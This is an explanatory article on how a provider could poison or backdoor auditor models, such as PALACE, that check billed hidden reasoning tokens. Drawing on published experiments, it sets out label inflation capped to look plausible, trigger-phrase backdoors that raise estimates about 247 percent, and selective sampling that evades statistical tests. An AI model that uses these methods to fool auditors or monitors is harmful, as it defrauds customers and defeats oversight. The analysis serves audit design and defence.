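# Poisoning and backdoors in auditor models trained on the audited provider's data

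## What is an auditor model, and why does the audited provider supply its training data?

An auditor model is a machine-learning model that estimates or judges some property of a company's AI service, so that an outsider can check the company's own report of it. The model learns from examples, and in some audits these come from the company under audit (the provider) because nobody else has them. A dishonest provider can tamper with the examples before handing them over. This is called data poisoning. An auditor model trained on poisoned data may err in the provider's favour on a whole class of cases, or only when the provider gives a hidden signal.

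Researchers have tried this attack on an auditor model that checks bills for language-model services. The customer pays for text that the provider keeps hidden, and the auditor model estimates the amount of that text.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. After a price cut in July 2026, OpenAI's mid-range model GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers, and the provider charges for the trace as output without showing it. The trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*.

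Other large providers bill similarly. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning but returns a summary, so the billed token count does not match the text the customer sees. According to its later documentation, the charge stays the same when the service omits the summary. Google charges for the sum of output and thinking tokens for its Gemini models, according to a reply in its developer forum, *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*

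The sample usage record in OpenAI's guide lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. At Terra's price, such a request would cost about 1.4 cents, including 1.2 cents for text the customer never sees. If the provider reported twice as many reasoning tokens, the charge would rise to about 2.7 cents and the customer would see the same answer. The hidden share is often larger: *CoIn* (2025), which proposes a different kind of token audit, reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites one evaluation run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning made up more than 60 percent of that cost, so overstating it by 30 percent would have added more than $12,000.

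*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate such a bill. In naive inflation, the provider reports a higher number. In adaptive inflation, it pads the reasoning trace with irrelevant or low-effort text. A provider can also raise revenue by lengthening the visible answer, since revenue rises with every token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, audited 15 commercial services for that practice and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with it. Their audit relies on visible text, so it cannot check hidden tokens.

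Billing errors happen. In July 2026 a customer, Ben_B, reported in the thread *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's developer forum that a request for a single chess move had produced a four-character answer and a charge for 466,818 output tokens. The same usage record listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens. The customer's timings also made the larger figure doubtful, since the model would have had to write about 2,000 tokens a second for 226 seconds, whereas the reasoning counts implied a steady 60 to 92 tokens a second across 715 calls. OpenAI's staff escalated the report to a specialist team, and nothing in the thread suggests that the customer was overcharged on purpose.

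Outlook Business, citing a report by The Information, wrote that the start-up Vaudit had found an estimated $1.7 million of overcharges in $34 million of AI invoices from 60 companies. Vaudit sells such audits, so it has a stake in the result. The providers denied systemic errors but repaid about 80 percent of the disputed fees. Errors can also favor customers. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 that it had undercounted most subscribers' usage during the launch week of GPT-6.2.

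None of these cases shows a provider inflating hidden counts on purpose, but the chess case shows how few ways customers have to check them. Ben_B noticed the error because two of OpenAI's figures contradicted each other. If a provider raised both figures together, the customer would have little besides the response time to check them against. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes customers in November 2026 as receiving token bills with limited evidence behind them, and proposes a system of signed records and proofs. Without such a system, an outsider has only the prompt, the answer and the reported token count, and can only estimate whether the count is right.

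### Training data, poisoning and backdoors

An auditor model makes that estimate. The table explains the machine-learning terms needed to understand the rest of the subject, using one invented request as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example from token billing |
|---|---|---|
| Training record | One example from which a model learns | A question about compound interest, the service's answer, and a reasoning count of 1,800 tokens |
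| Label | The value attached to a record as its correct answer | The figure 1,800 |
| Ground truth | The true value of what the audit measures | The 600 tokens that the service really generated |
| Poisoning | Altering training data so that the model errs in a way the attacker wants | The provider writes 1,800 where the truth was 600 |
| Backdoor | A learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present | The auditor model estimates normally, but triples its estimate for answers with a certain opening phrase |
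| Trigger | The signal that activates a backdoor | The opening phrase |

When a data set is labeled honestly, each label equals the ground truth, so the two are easy to confuse. Training uses only the labels, so a model that reproduces them perfectly will be wrong wherever they are wrong.

### How PALACE estimates a hidden count

PALACE, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the auditor model that researchers have attacked. It predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer, the two pieces of text the customer has.

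To learn this, the model needs records whose reasoning length is known, and when a service hides its reasoning, only the provider knows that length. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons providers hide it: competitors could train similar models on the traces, attackers could use them to get around safety mechanisms, and the intermediate steps might leak private information. Records from another company's model would be a poor substitute, because reasoning length varies with the model, the subject and the settings. OpenAI's guide, for example, lists effort levels from "none" to "xhigh". Wang and colleagues therefore require the provider to release a small data set, which they call auxiliary data, from its own models.

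This arrangement requires less of the provider than *CoIn*, in which the provider must build a cryptographic record of its reasoning traces and respond to the auditor's requests about them. In PALACE, the provider only has to supply the training data. The customer sends no extra requests, and the reasoning traces produced for real customers stay hidden.

Each supplied record contains a prompt, the reasoning trace and the final answer. The number of tokens in the trace is the label. The auditor fine-tunes a small open language model (continues its training) on general questions until it can estimate reasoning length from the prompt and answer. Wang and colleagues tried versions of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.2 with between one and three billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models behind the audited services.

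Further training adapts the model to a subject such as mathematics or coding. The model receives the problem, the answer and the token length of each, writes out some reasoning of its own, and ends with a number. It does this several times for the same record, and each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1:

R = max(0, 1 − |prediction − truth| / truth)

If the true count is 2,000, a prediction of 1,500 or 2,500 scores 0.75, and a prediction of 4,000 or more scores 0. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version. Training produces a separate module of adjustments to the general model for each subject.

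The "truth" in this formula is the label in the supplied record. Suppose the service generated 2,000 tokens but the record lists 6,000. A correct prediction of 2,000 then earns a reward of 0.33, while a prediction of 6,000 earns the full reward, so training pushes the auditor model toward the false figure even when the procedure works as designed.

To run an audit, the customer submits a prompt, the answer and the request settings. A small classifier, called a router, assigns the prompt to one of four subject areas and loads the matching module. Wang and colleagues found this more accurate in nearly every subject area than using a single module trained on all four. The auditor model predicts a count and widens it into a tolerance interval. PALACE flags the provider's report if it deviates from the prediction by more than a threshold, for which Wang and colleagues do not set a value. A high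 proportion of flagged reports, or a large cumulative error over many requests, suggests that the provider is inflating its counts.

They did set a criterion for scoring their own system, counting a prediction as correct if it is within 33 percent of the true count. The next table gives their results for the version built on Qwen2.5-1.5B and for a simple neural network whose only inputs are the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

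| Measure (percent) | General | Mathematics | Coding | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALACE, correct predictions | 88.40 | 63.81 | 58.39 | 59.71 |
| Lengths only, correct predictions | 67.86 | 27.11 | 44.95 | 44.99 |
| PALACE, average error per request | 18.43 | 36.48 | 48.46 | 33.60 |
| PALACE, error in the total over all requests | 4.80 | 6.72 | 7.75 | 16.68 |

PALACE's high score on general questions is partly due to how little their reasoning lengths vary. When Wang and colleagues sorted their records into five groups of roughly equal size, the middle three groups of general questions ran from 500 to 1,100 reasoning tokens. A constant guess of 750 would be correct for any count between about 565 and 1,120. In mathematics, the same three groups ran from 2,000 to 10,000. The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, because the lengths for medical questions vary almost as little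 and PALACE still misses two in five of them.

With a flagging threshold of 33 percent, more than a third of honest reports on mathematics would be flagged, so a single flag is weak evidence. Totals are more informative because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Over the mathematics test set, the sum of the predictions missed the true sum by 6.72 percent. An error of that size could hide a provider adding 5 percent to every count, but not one doubling its counts. So even a noisy auditor model limits how much a dishonest provider can add without being detected, as long as the model's training labels are true. To inflate its counts much further, the provider has to shift the model's predictions.

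### The assumption about the supplied data

Wang and colleagues assume that the labels are honest. They require the supplied data to be "verifiable and guaranteed to be entirely generated by" the provider's own models, and describe releasing such data as the provider's obligation. They do not explain how anyone would verify the data or who would guarantee it. PALACE does not include signed records, independent re-runs of the prompts or penalties for false records.

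An auditor with the provider's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could recount the released traces itself and catch any label that didn't match its trace. It could not tell whether the model wrote the whole trace while answering or the provider padded it afterwards. Even if somebody enforced the guarantee, a provider could run each prompt several times and release the longest trace, since every record would still come entirely from its own models.

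Wang and colleagues argue that cryptographic checks offer little assurance because a provider controls the whole pipeline and "can selectively expose data". The same objection applies to their own method, PALACE, which depends on a small data set released by the provider. Their limitations section acknowledges this dependence and suggests that more diverse or validated samples could broaden the audit's coverage, but it doesn't discuss whether the provider might be dishonest.

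The experiments could not have exposed the problem, because no provider with something to gain took part in them. Wang and colleagues assembled four public data sets of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, an openly released model, and from a smaller model distilled from it. The mathematics set alone holds 220,000 problems with two to four traces each. Anyone could check the length of these traces, and their publishers were not charging customers for them. The accuracy figures are therefore a fair test of whether reasoning length is predictable at all from honest training data, but they don't show what happens when the labels come from a company whose income depends on them.

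### What a dishonest provider controls

A threat model sets out who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (2025). Hoque and colleagues specify these details for token audits.

Hoque and colleagues assume that the attacker is the provider, acting alone and for money. The provider wants to report more tokens than it generated and still pass the audit, charging the customer for every extra token. The paper does not cover collusion between provider and auditor, manipulation by users, or honest over-reasoning, where a model generates more tokens than the task needs but the provider bills for them accurately.

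The provider chooses the prompts, traces and answers in the training data it supplies, and the count attached to each record. During use, the customer contributes only the prompt. The provider runs the model, generates the hidden trace and the answer, and reports the count. The auditor model reads the prompt and the answer, so the provider controls one of its two inputs as well as the number being checked. The provider can often also run the audit privately beforehand to see whether a report would pass.

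The two kinds of control work together. If a request uses 500 hidden tokens, a sound auditor model might predict about 500, and a report of 1,500 would stand out. But if poisoned records have trained the model to predict 1,500 for such requests, the same report matches the prediction exactly. More generally, Hoque and colleagues note that raising the estimate by some number of tokens lets the provider report that many more, with the same deviation an honest report would have from the original estimate. In their tests, altered labels and a trigger phrase each raised the estimates.

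Hoque and colleagues call this a trust paradox, because every audit has to rely on something, and these audits rely on the material that the provider has the strongest reason to manipulate. They distinguish this from the proxy gap, which is the difference between what an audit checks and what it is meant to establish. PALACE checks whether a reported token count is close to a predicted one, but it is meant to establish that the service generated the tokens. The gap would remain even if the training data were honest, because the same prompt and answer can follow from reasoning of very different lengths. Poisoning lets the provider control where the gap occurs and how large it is.

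Much of the worry about poisoning concerns a different attacker, an outsider who slips bad records into data that somebody else collects, for instance from the web. The outsider usually controls only a small share of the data, though that can be enough. A 2025 slide presentation by Vassilev of NIST puts the share sufficient to induce failures at about 0.001 percent. But the attack has to succeed despite the many clean records, and the model's developer, who wants a model that works, can compare suspicious records with the rest.

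A provider that supplies the whole data set faces neither obstacle. It can choose the poisoning rate, which is the share of records altered, and the main restraint is that the data must look ordinary to an auditor who has nothing to compare them with. The provider is easier to identify than an outsider, however, because a false record in the supplied data has a known source, and it has contracts and a reputation to lose if somebody can prove the falsehood. A backdoor suits the provider unusually well because it writes every answer that the auditor model reads. It can add the trigger to its answers to exactly those requests for which it wants to charge more, whereas an outsider must still find a way to get the trigger in front of the finished model.

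## How can the provider bias the auditor's estimates?

A provider can bias the auditor model by attaching false counts to some of the records it supplies, or by choosing which accurate records to supply. Researchers have tested false counts on PALACE itself. The evidence on selecting records comes from fairness audits and from experiments on other kinds of training data, so it applies less directly to PALACE.

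### False labels

Hoque and colleagues poisoned the version of PALACE that adapts to particular subjects. They used Glaive reasoning-v1-20m, a public collection of reasoning traces, and altered 10 percent of the training records. They altered only records with fewer than 600 reasoning tokens and multiplied each true count by five, so a record with 400 tokens received the label 2,000.

They also capped the false labels so that none would stand out. In a subset of 15,000 records, the mean count was 953.76 tokens and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 654.5. A common rule of thumb treats values within three standard deviations of the mean as ordinary, which gave a ceiling of 953.76 + 3 × 654.5, or about 2,917 tokens. Shorter traces can be inflated by a larger factor before they reach this ceiling. For example, a count of 500 can grow fivefold, but doubling a count of 1,500 would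 exceed the limit.

The poisoned model overestimated 47.16 percent of the samples below 600 tokens, by 38.58 percent on average. If its estimates for the other short samples did not change, the average rise across all short samples was about 18 percent. Estimates for long traces barely changed. The error also spread to traces of 600 to 800 tokens, whose labels were unaltered, probably because the model reads only the prompt and the answer, and a request that took 700 tokens can look much like one that took 500.

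PALACE checks a provider's report only against its own estimate, so raising that estimate lets the provider charge more. Suppose a request used 500 hidden tokens, PALACE estimates this correctly, and the auditor flags any report more than 33 percent away from the estimate. The provider could then report up to 665 tokens. If poisoning raises the estimate by 38.58 percent, to 693, the limit rises to about 922, and the provider could overcharge by 84 percent instead of 33 percent. An honest report of 500 would still pass, since it is 28 percent below the new estimate.

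At GPT-5.6 Terra's price of $12 per million output tokens, the 257 extra tokens that poisoning lets the provider bill cost the customer only about 0.3 cents per request, or roughly $3,100 over a million such requests. The provider would also have to find out which requests receive the higher estimate, because more than half of the short requests did not. It could do this by training its own copy of the auditor model on the records it supplied.

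The pattern of the errors resembles that of a subpopulation attack. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes availability attacks, which make a model worse everywhere, from targeted attacks on a few chosen inputs. A subpopulation attack falls between them. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a version in which the attacker changes only labels, and aims to make the model fail on one group of inputs while its predictions for all others stay the same. In Hoque and colleagues' test, the group consisted of requests with short reasoning.

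### How the training objective changes the effect

How far a false label moves the estimate depends on the auditor model's training objective. For example, suppose a group of records all have a true count of x tokens, and the provider relabels a share r of them as 5x. The model cannot tell the records apart, so it has to give them all the same prediction.

Many prediction models learn by minimising squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and label. The prediction that does this is the average of the labels:

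(1 − r) · x + r · 5x = x(1 + 4r)

Each false label raises the estimate. Relabelling a tenth of the records makes it 40 percent too high.

PALACE's reward falls in proportion to the relative error and stops at zero. Predicting x scores 1 on every honest record and 0.2 on every relabelled one, for an average of 1 − 0.8r. Predicting the false figure, 5x, scores 0 on the honest records and 1 on the relabelled ones, for an average of r. No prediction between x and 5x scores higher than the better of these two, so the false figure gives the highest average reward only when r exceeds 5/9, or about 56 percent. The next table gives the best predictions for x = 500.

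| Share of records relabelled from 500 to 2,500 | Best prediction under squared error | Best prediction under PALACE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 700 | 500 |
| One third | 1,167 | 500 |
| 50 percent | 1,500 | 500 |
| 60 percent | 1,700 | 2,500 |

Squared error averages the labels, whereas PALACE's reward works more like a vote, so the provider must relabel more than half of a group of records to make the false figure the best prediction. The threshold is above one half because predicting the true figure still earns a little reward on the relabelled records, while predicting the false figure earns none on the honest ones. If the provider only doubled the labels, it would have to relabel two thirds of the group, because predicting the true figure would then earn half the reward on each relabelled record.

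The model may not switch from predicting 500 to predicting 2,500 even when the relabelled share is 56 percent. Until that share passes 83 percent, predictions slightly above 500 score lower on average than 500 does. The model therefore has to try some predictions far above its usual range during training for the higher score at 2,500 to affect what it learns.

An auditor can therefore limit the damage from a few false labels by choosing an objective of this kind. The protection depends on honest records outnumbering false ones within each group of similar records, and a provider that supplies all the data can concentrate its changes in one such group. If one recognisable type of request makes up 5 percent of the records, relabelling 60 percent of that type alters only 3 percent of the data set. *Fragile Giants* reports that such attacks work better when the attacker chooses the group using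 the model's internal representations of the data, which show which inputs the model treats as similar.

Real records have different true counts, which makes the threshold much less sharp. For example, five records that look alike might have true counts of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens. Under PALACE's reward, the best single prediction is 400, because the reward measures error relative to the label and so heavily penalises overshooting a short trace. If the provider relabels the 300-token record as 1,500, the best prediction rises to 500, although only one record in five is false. The increase comes from losing the low label that had held the prediction down. Under squared error, the same change would raise the prediction from 500 to 740.

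This may be why the measured effect was moderate. In Wang and colleagues' general questions, about a fifth of the records have fewer than 500 reasoning tokens and another fifth have between 500 and 700, so roughly 30 percent have fewer than 600. If Hoque and colleagues' data are similar, altering 10 percent of all records meant relabelling about a third of the short ones. The simple version of the toy example would then predict a rise of 133 percent under squared error and none under PALACE's reward. The observed average rise of about 18 percent is between the two, as expected when the reward is applied to noisy data. Confirming this explanation would require tests with several poisoning rates and different training objectives, because a single rate is not enough.

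### Genuine records, chosen to mislead

A provider can bias the auditor's estimates without false labels by releasing only the longest of several runs. If the lengths of repeated runs followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 percent of the mean, the longest of four runs would exceed the mean by about 26 percent on average.

Researchers have studied this kind of selection for longer in fairness audits. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied a company that publishes part of its decision records as evidence that it treats two groups equally. The records are genuine, but the company picks them so that the published part looks fairer than the whole.

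A crude way to bias the auditor's estimates is to sort the records by group and decision, such as approved men, rejected men, approved women and rejected women, and draw the desired number from each. This can distort other features, such as the distribution of ages or incomes, and so reveal the manipulation. Fukuchi and colleagues' method draws the same numbers but chooses the individuals so that the published records resemble the full set as closely as possible. It measures this by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

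In one simulated example, a lender approves applicants whose income exceeds a cut-off and sets a lower cut-off for one group, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The lender publishes the records of 200 of its 1,000 applicants, chosen so that about 60 percent of each group appear as approved. To find enough rejected applicants in the favoured group, it can take people just below the cut-off, whose incomes are close to those of people just above it. The gap in approval rates in the published records is below 10 points.

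A detector then compared the incomes in these records with those of 200 other applicants, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. It raised an alarm in about 5 percent of trials, the same as its false-alarm rate for an honest lender. Crude sampling set off more alarms when the detector examined each group separately. The stealthy method also worked on real records from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers published 2,000 of 4,000 records, and this selection was no further from an independent reference set than a random sample was.

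The detector in the lending example had the incomes of its reference applicants but not the lender's decisions about them. Similarly, an auditor of hidden tokens can collect prompts and answers from customers, but not the true reasoning token counts.

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave the detector far more information. In their set-up, a supervisory authority holds the full data set, including the decisions, and applies seven statistical tests to the sample that the company submitted. They measure fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and regulators often require at least 0.8.

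Some of their methods alter records or invent new ones. Two others, which they call entropic, only change how likely each genuine record is to enter the sample. The table shows the highest ratio these two methods reached without failing any of the seven tests.

| Data set | True ratio | Best undetected, 10 percent sample | Best undetected, 20 percent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
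| Employment | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On Adult, the company could raise its apparent ratio from 0.30 to 0.54 with a 10 percent sample, but only to 0.42 with a 20 percent sample. Small samples vary more by chance, so a test has to tolerate larger departures from the full data, which the company can exploit. Neither figure reaches 0.8, so the tests would have kept this company from passing. The fraud data were much easier to manipulate because only about 1 percent of cases have the positive outcome, so changing the share of a few records can alter the ratio.

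These figures are close to a best case for the company. Lafargue and colleagues assumed the company knew which tests the authority would use, drew 100 candidate samples for each target ratio, and kept the best one that passed. But they also gave the authority the best possible reference, the full data. PALACE's auditor has no comparable reference for reasoning counts, so it could not run these tests on the labels.

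### From evaluation samples to training data

Both studies manipulate evaluation samples, from which an auditor calculates a single figure. In PALACE, the supplied records train a model that then estimates token counts for other requests. Selecting which records to supply would bias these estimates only if it changed the relation the model learns between text and token count.

The provider can bias the auditor's estimates by selecting training records by the count itself, for example by keeping the longest of several runs. The model then learns from true records that such requests usually take longer than they do. Comparing the prompts with customers' prompts would not reveal this selection, because it leaves the prompts unchanged. Choosing which prompts to include does not necessarily bias the estimates. If the provider supplied mostly hard mathematics problems, with a fair sample of traces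 for each, a capable model could still learn the correct count for each kind of problem. In practice, though, the choice of prompts may also mislead a small model that has seen few examples of a subject.

Omitting records can change a fitted result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculated how much each observation in several economics studies affected the conclusion, then removed the most influential ones. In some studies, dropping less than 1 percent of the sample reversed the result. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. The standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty, did not reflect this sensitivity. Other results held up after the removal of 5 or even 10 percent of the sample.

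The comparison with token counts is limited because reversing the sign of a small effect requires leaving out far fewer records than raising an average substantially. Counts cannot be negative, so leaving out 1 percent of a group of records can raise the group's average count by only about 1 percent. To raise it by 38.58 percent, the size of the error in the label-poisoning test, a provider would have to leave out at least 28 percent. Leaving out that many would be conspicuous in a fixed survey sample, but a provider can generate as many records as it likes, and the auditor sees only those the provider hands over.

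Selection on that scale does change what language models learn. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with preference data, in which each record pairs a better answer with a worse one. The researchers used a small model to score 740,000 existing pairs and selected 25,000 that would encourage flattery or, in another run, harmful behaviour. They discarded about 97 percent of the pairs and rewrote none. They then trained five models on each selection, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. The trained models showed more of the chosen trait than models trained on a random subset.

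Finding the records that most influence a model is also starting to take less computation. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a method that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, and warns that someone could use it to choose which records to include or remove to steer a model.

These results make it likely that a provider could bias a token auditor with genuine records, but they do not establish by how much. Hoque and colleagues tested altered labels and triggers, not the selection of genuine records. The possible gain is limited because a genuine record cannot show a longer trace than the service produced. If similar requests always need similar amounts of reasoning, the provider has little variation to exploit. Reasoning lengths vary much more in mathematics, although part of that variation reflects differences between problems, which the auditor can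 learn.

### Preference leakage

Training data can also bias a model unintentionally. The best-studied case involves judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge tends to favour a model trained on text written by the judge itself or by a related model.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a smaller "student" model was trained on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the students against each other. The score compares two judges at a time. It measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If one judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other gives that student 40 percent,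 the average is 50 percent and the excess is 20 percent of that average. The final score averages this excess over the two students.

For students built on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6 percent when the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent when they were LLaMA and Gemini, and close to zero when they were GPT-4o and LLaMA, so the effect is common but not universal. It weakened when the judges were less closely related to the data generators. The score fell to 8.9 percent with different models from the same series, and to 2.8 percent with more distant members of the same family. The effect also grew with the share of the related model's text in the training data, and the researchers found no minimum share below which it disappeared.

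The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers, identifying them about as well as by guessing. But a simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time, which suggests that the training text left traces of style and format. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

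In an audit, the judge would learn from the provider's text and then grade the provider's models. Li and colleagues include this case in their definition of preference leakage, but their experiment on inherited preferences tested the reverse, in which the data generator had learned from the judge. That experiment produced scores of 19.3 and 22.3 percent.

Later work gives some reason to expect a bias in the audit case too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no model grading its own answers. To avoid mistaking good answers for favouritism, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family gave it between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the others did. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced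 the measured family effect by 61 percent. Training on a provider's text would normally make that text more predictable to the judge, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) complicate this expectation in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They trained Llama models on answers written by people, by several models or by a single Llama model, and measured how strongly each trained model preferred its own output. This preference generally fell, even after training on the single Llama model's answers, though it fell least in that case and most after training on human text. A single source may therefore preserve an existing bias without adding a new one.

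The risk is probably small for PALACE, because its auditor model estimates a number rather than choosing between answers. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing and programming. An auditor model that grades the quality or fairness of a provider's answers would be more exposed. In Li and colleagues' tests, neither asking the judge to avoid bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped. The best remedy adjusted the judge's scores using a held-out set of examples, which cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. In an audit, this correction would be only as reliable as the held-out examples, so they would have to come from someone other than the provider.

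## How does a hidden trigger work in an auditor model?

With false labels alone, Hoque and colleagues raised PALACE's estimates for fewer than half of the short requests, and the provider could not directly choose which ones. With a backdoor, the provider can choose them by putting the trigger only in the answers to requests it wants to overcharge for.

### Learning a conditional rule

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains the mechanism with a small language model that answers factual questions. Users sometimes suggest a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the training records teach the model to give the right one. In a fraction of the records, the attacker puts a fixed phrase before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still corrects users' mistakes unless the phrase is present, in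 which case it agrees with them.

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a working backdoor, this rate is close to 100 percent. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. In this example, clean accuracy stayed at about 88 percent, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing unusual.

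The model learns the rule because training reduces its errors on the records. In a token audit, for example, some records might carry both a trigger and an inflated count. If the model raised its estimates for all similar requests, it would fit these records better but make larger errors on the honest records. It can fit both kinds of record by raising its estimate only when the trigger is present.

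A trigger removes the protection that PALACE's reward offers when honest records outnumber similar false ones, because it lets the model tell the two apart. Every record that contains the trigger has a false label. Suppose the true count is 500 and the false label is 2,917. On a record with the trigger, predicting 500 earns a reward of 0.17, predicting 1,000 earns 0.34, and predicting 2,917 earns 1. The reward rises with each step toward the false label, so the model can learn it gradually, without first having to make a prediction far outside its usual range. On records without the trigger, 500 remains the best prediction.

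Honest records can help teach the rule. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers later added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read 9.8 percent of them as 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 extra, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent, while the network misread at most 0.3 percent of images without the patch as 7.

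Without the extra images, the model could predict the label 7 from either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, because the two always occurred together. The extra images showed the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch could explain the label 7. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not have this effect, so it came from showing the same shapes with other labels rather than from the amount of data.

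An auditor model probably needs less of this contrast for its trigger to work, because it reads the same kind of text during an audit as it did in training. In the digit experiment, the patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4 themselves, with or without the extra images. Honest records also help confine the behaviour to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on 90 poisoned examples alone adopted a persona even without the trigger. When 3,000 ordinary examples were added, it did so only with the trigger.

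The unaltered records also preserve the auditor model's ordinary accuracy. If the provider alters 5 percent of 10,000 records, the model can still learn the true relation between text and token count from the other 9,500. A small loss of accuracy would be hard to notice, since the unpoisoned PALACE model already misses more than a third of the counts in mathematics.

### The backdoor test on PALACE

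Hoque and colleagues tested a backdoor using the same version of PALACE and the same public collection of reasoning traces as in their test of false labels. They placed a short, natural-sounding phrase at the start of the answer in 5.2 percent of training samples with fewer than 600 reasoning tokens. They replaced these samples' labels with randomly varied values centred on 2,917 tokens, the limit they had already set for a plausible label.

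The researchers do not make clear whether the 5.2 percent is a share of all training samples or only of the short ones. If it is a share of the short ones, and these make up about 30 percent of the data, as they do in the general questions that Wang and colleagues used, the researchers altered about 1.6 percent of all records.

The trigger raised the estimate for 99.91 percent of the samples that contained it, by 247.16 percent on average. According to Hoque and colleagues, the estimates for answers without the trigger stayed close to those of the unpoisoned model. The next table compares this result with their test of false labels. Its last two rows use the earlier example of a 500-token request and a flagging threshold of 33 percent.

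| | False labels only | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with a raised estimate | 47.16 percent of those below 600 tokens | 99.91 percent of those with the trigger |
| Average rise | 38.58 percent | 247.16 percent |
| Estimate for a 500-token request after an average rise | 693 | 1,736 |
| Highest report that passes | 922 | 2,309 |

The backdoor adds about 1,640 tokens to the 665 that the provider could report without any poisoning. At GPT-5.6 Terra's price, the added tokens come to about $19,700 over a million such requests, compared with $3,100 for false labels alone.

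Comparing totals over many requests is usually more reliable, but it does not expose the overcharge either. Suppose that 1,000 requests each use 500 hidden tokens. The provider adds the trigger to 100 of the answers and reports 1,736 tokens for each of those. It bills 623,600 tokens in total instead of 500,000, an overcharge of almost 25 percent. If the trigger raises the auditor model's estimates by the average amount, they add up to the same inflated total.

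The provider has to coordinate the trigger phrase with the bill. If it added the phrase but reported the true 500 tokens, the auditor would flag the report as far too low. The provider can easily avoid this because it controls both the phrase and the bill. It can also leave out the phrase and bill honestly whenever it suspects a request comes from the auditor. If it stops cheating altogether, the learned rule remains in the auditor model, but later answers no longer activate it.

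Even an unpoisoned auditor model's estimate changes with the wording of an answer. Hoque and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant token to the end of an answer raised PALACE's estimate by 82.4 tokens on average, and that rewriting answers to be longer raised it by 30.30 percent. The backdoor's average effect was about eight times that of the longer rewriting, so a few extra words alone are unlikely to explain most of it.

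The size of the effect depends on how the test was set up. The ceiling on false labels, rather than PALACE's detection threshold, limited the average rise, so a provider willing to supply less plausible labels might achieve more. However, the researchers tried several candidate signals and reported the result for the one they selected, so a phrase chosen at random might achieve less. The effect would also be smaller for longer traces, which have less room to grow under the same ceiling.

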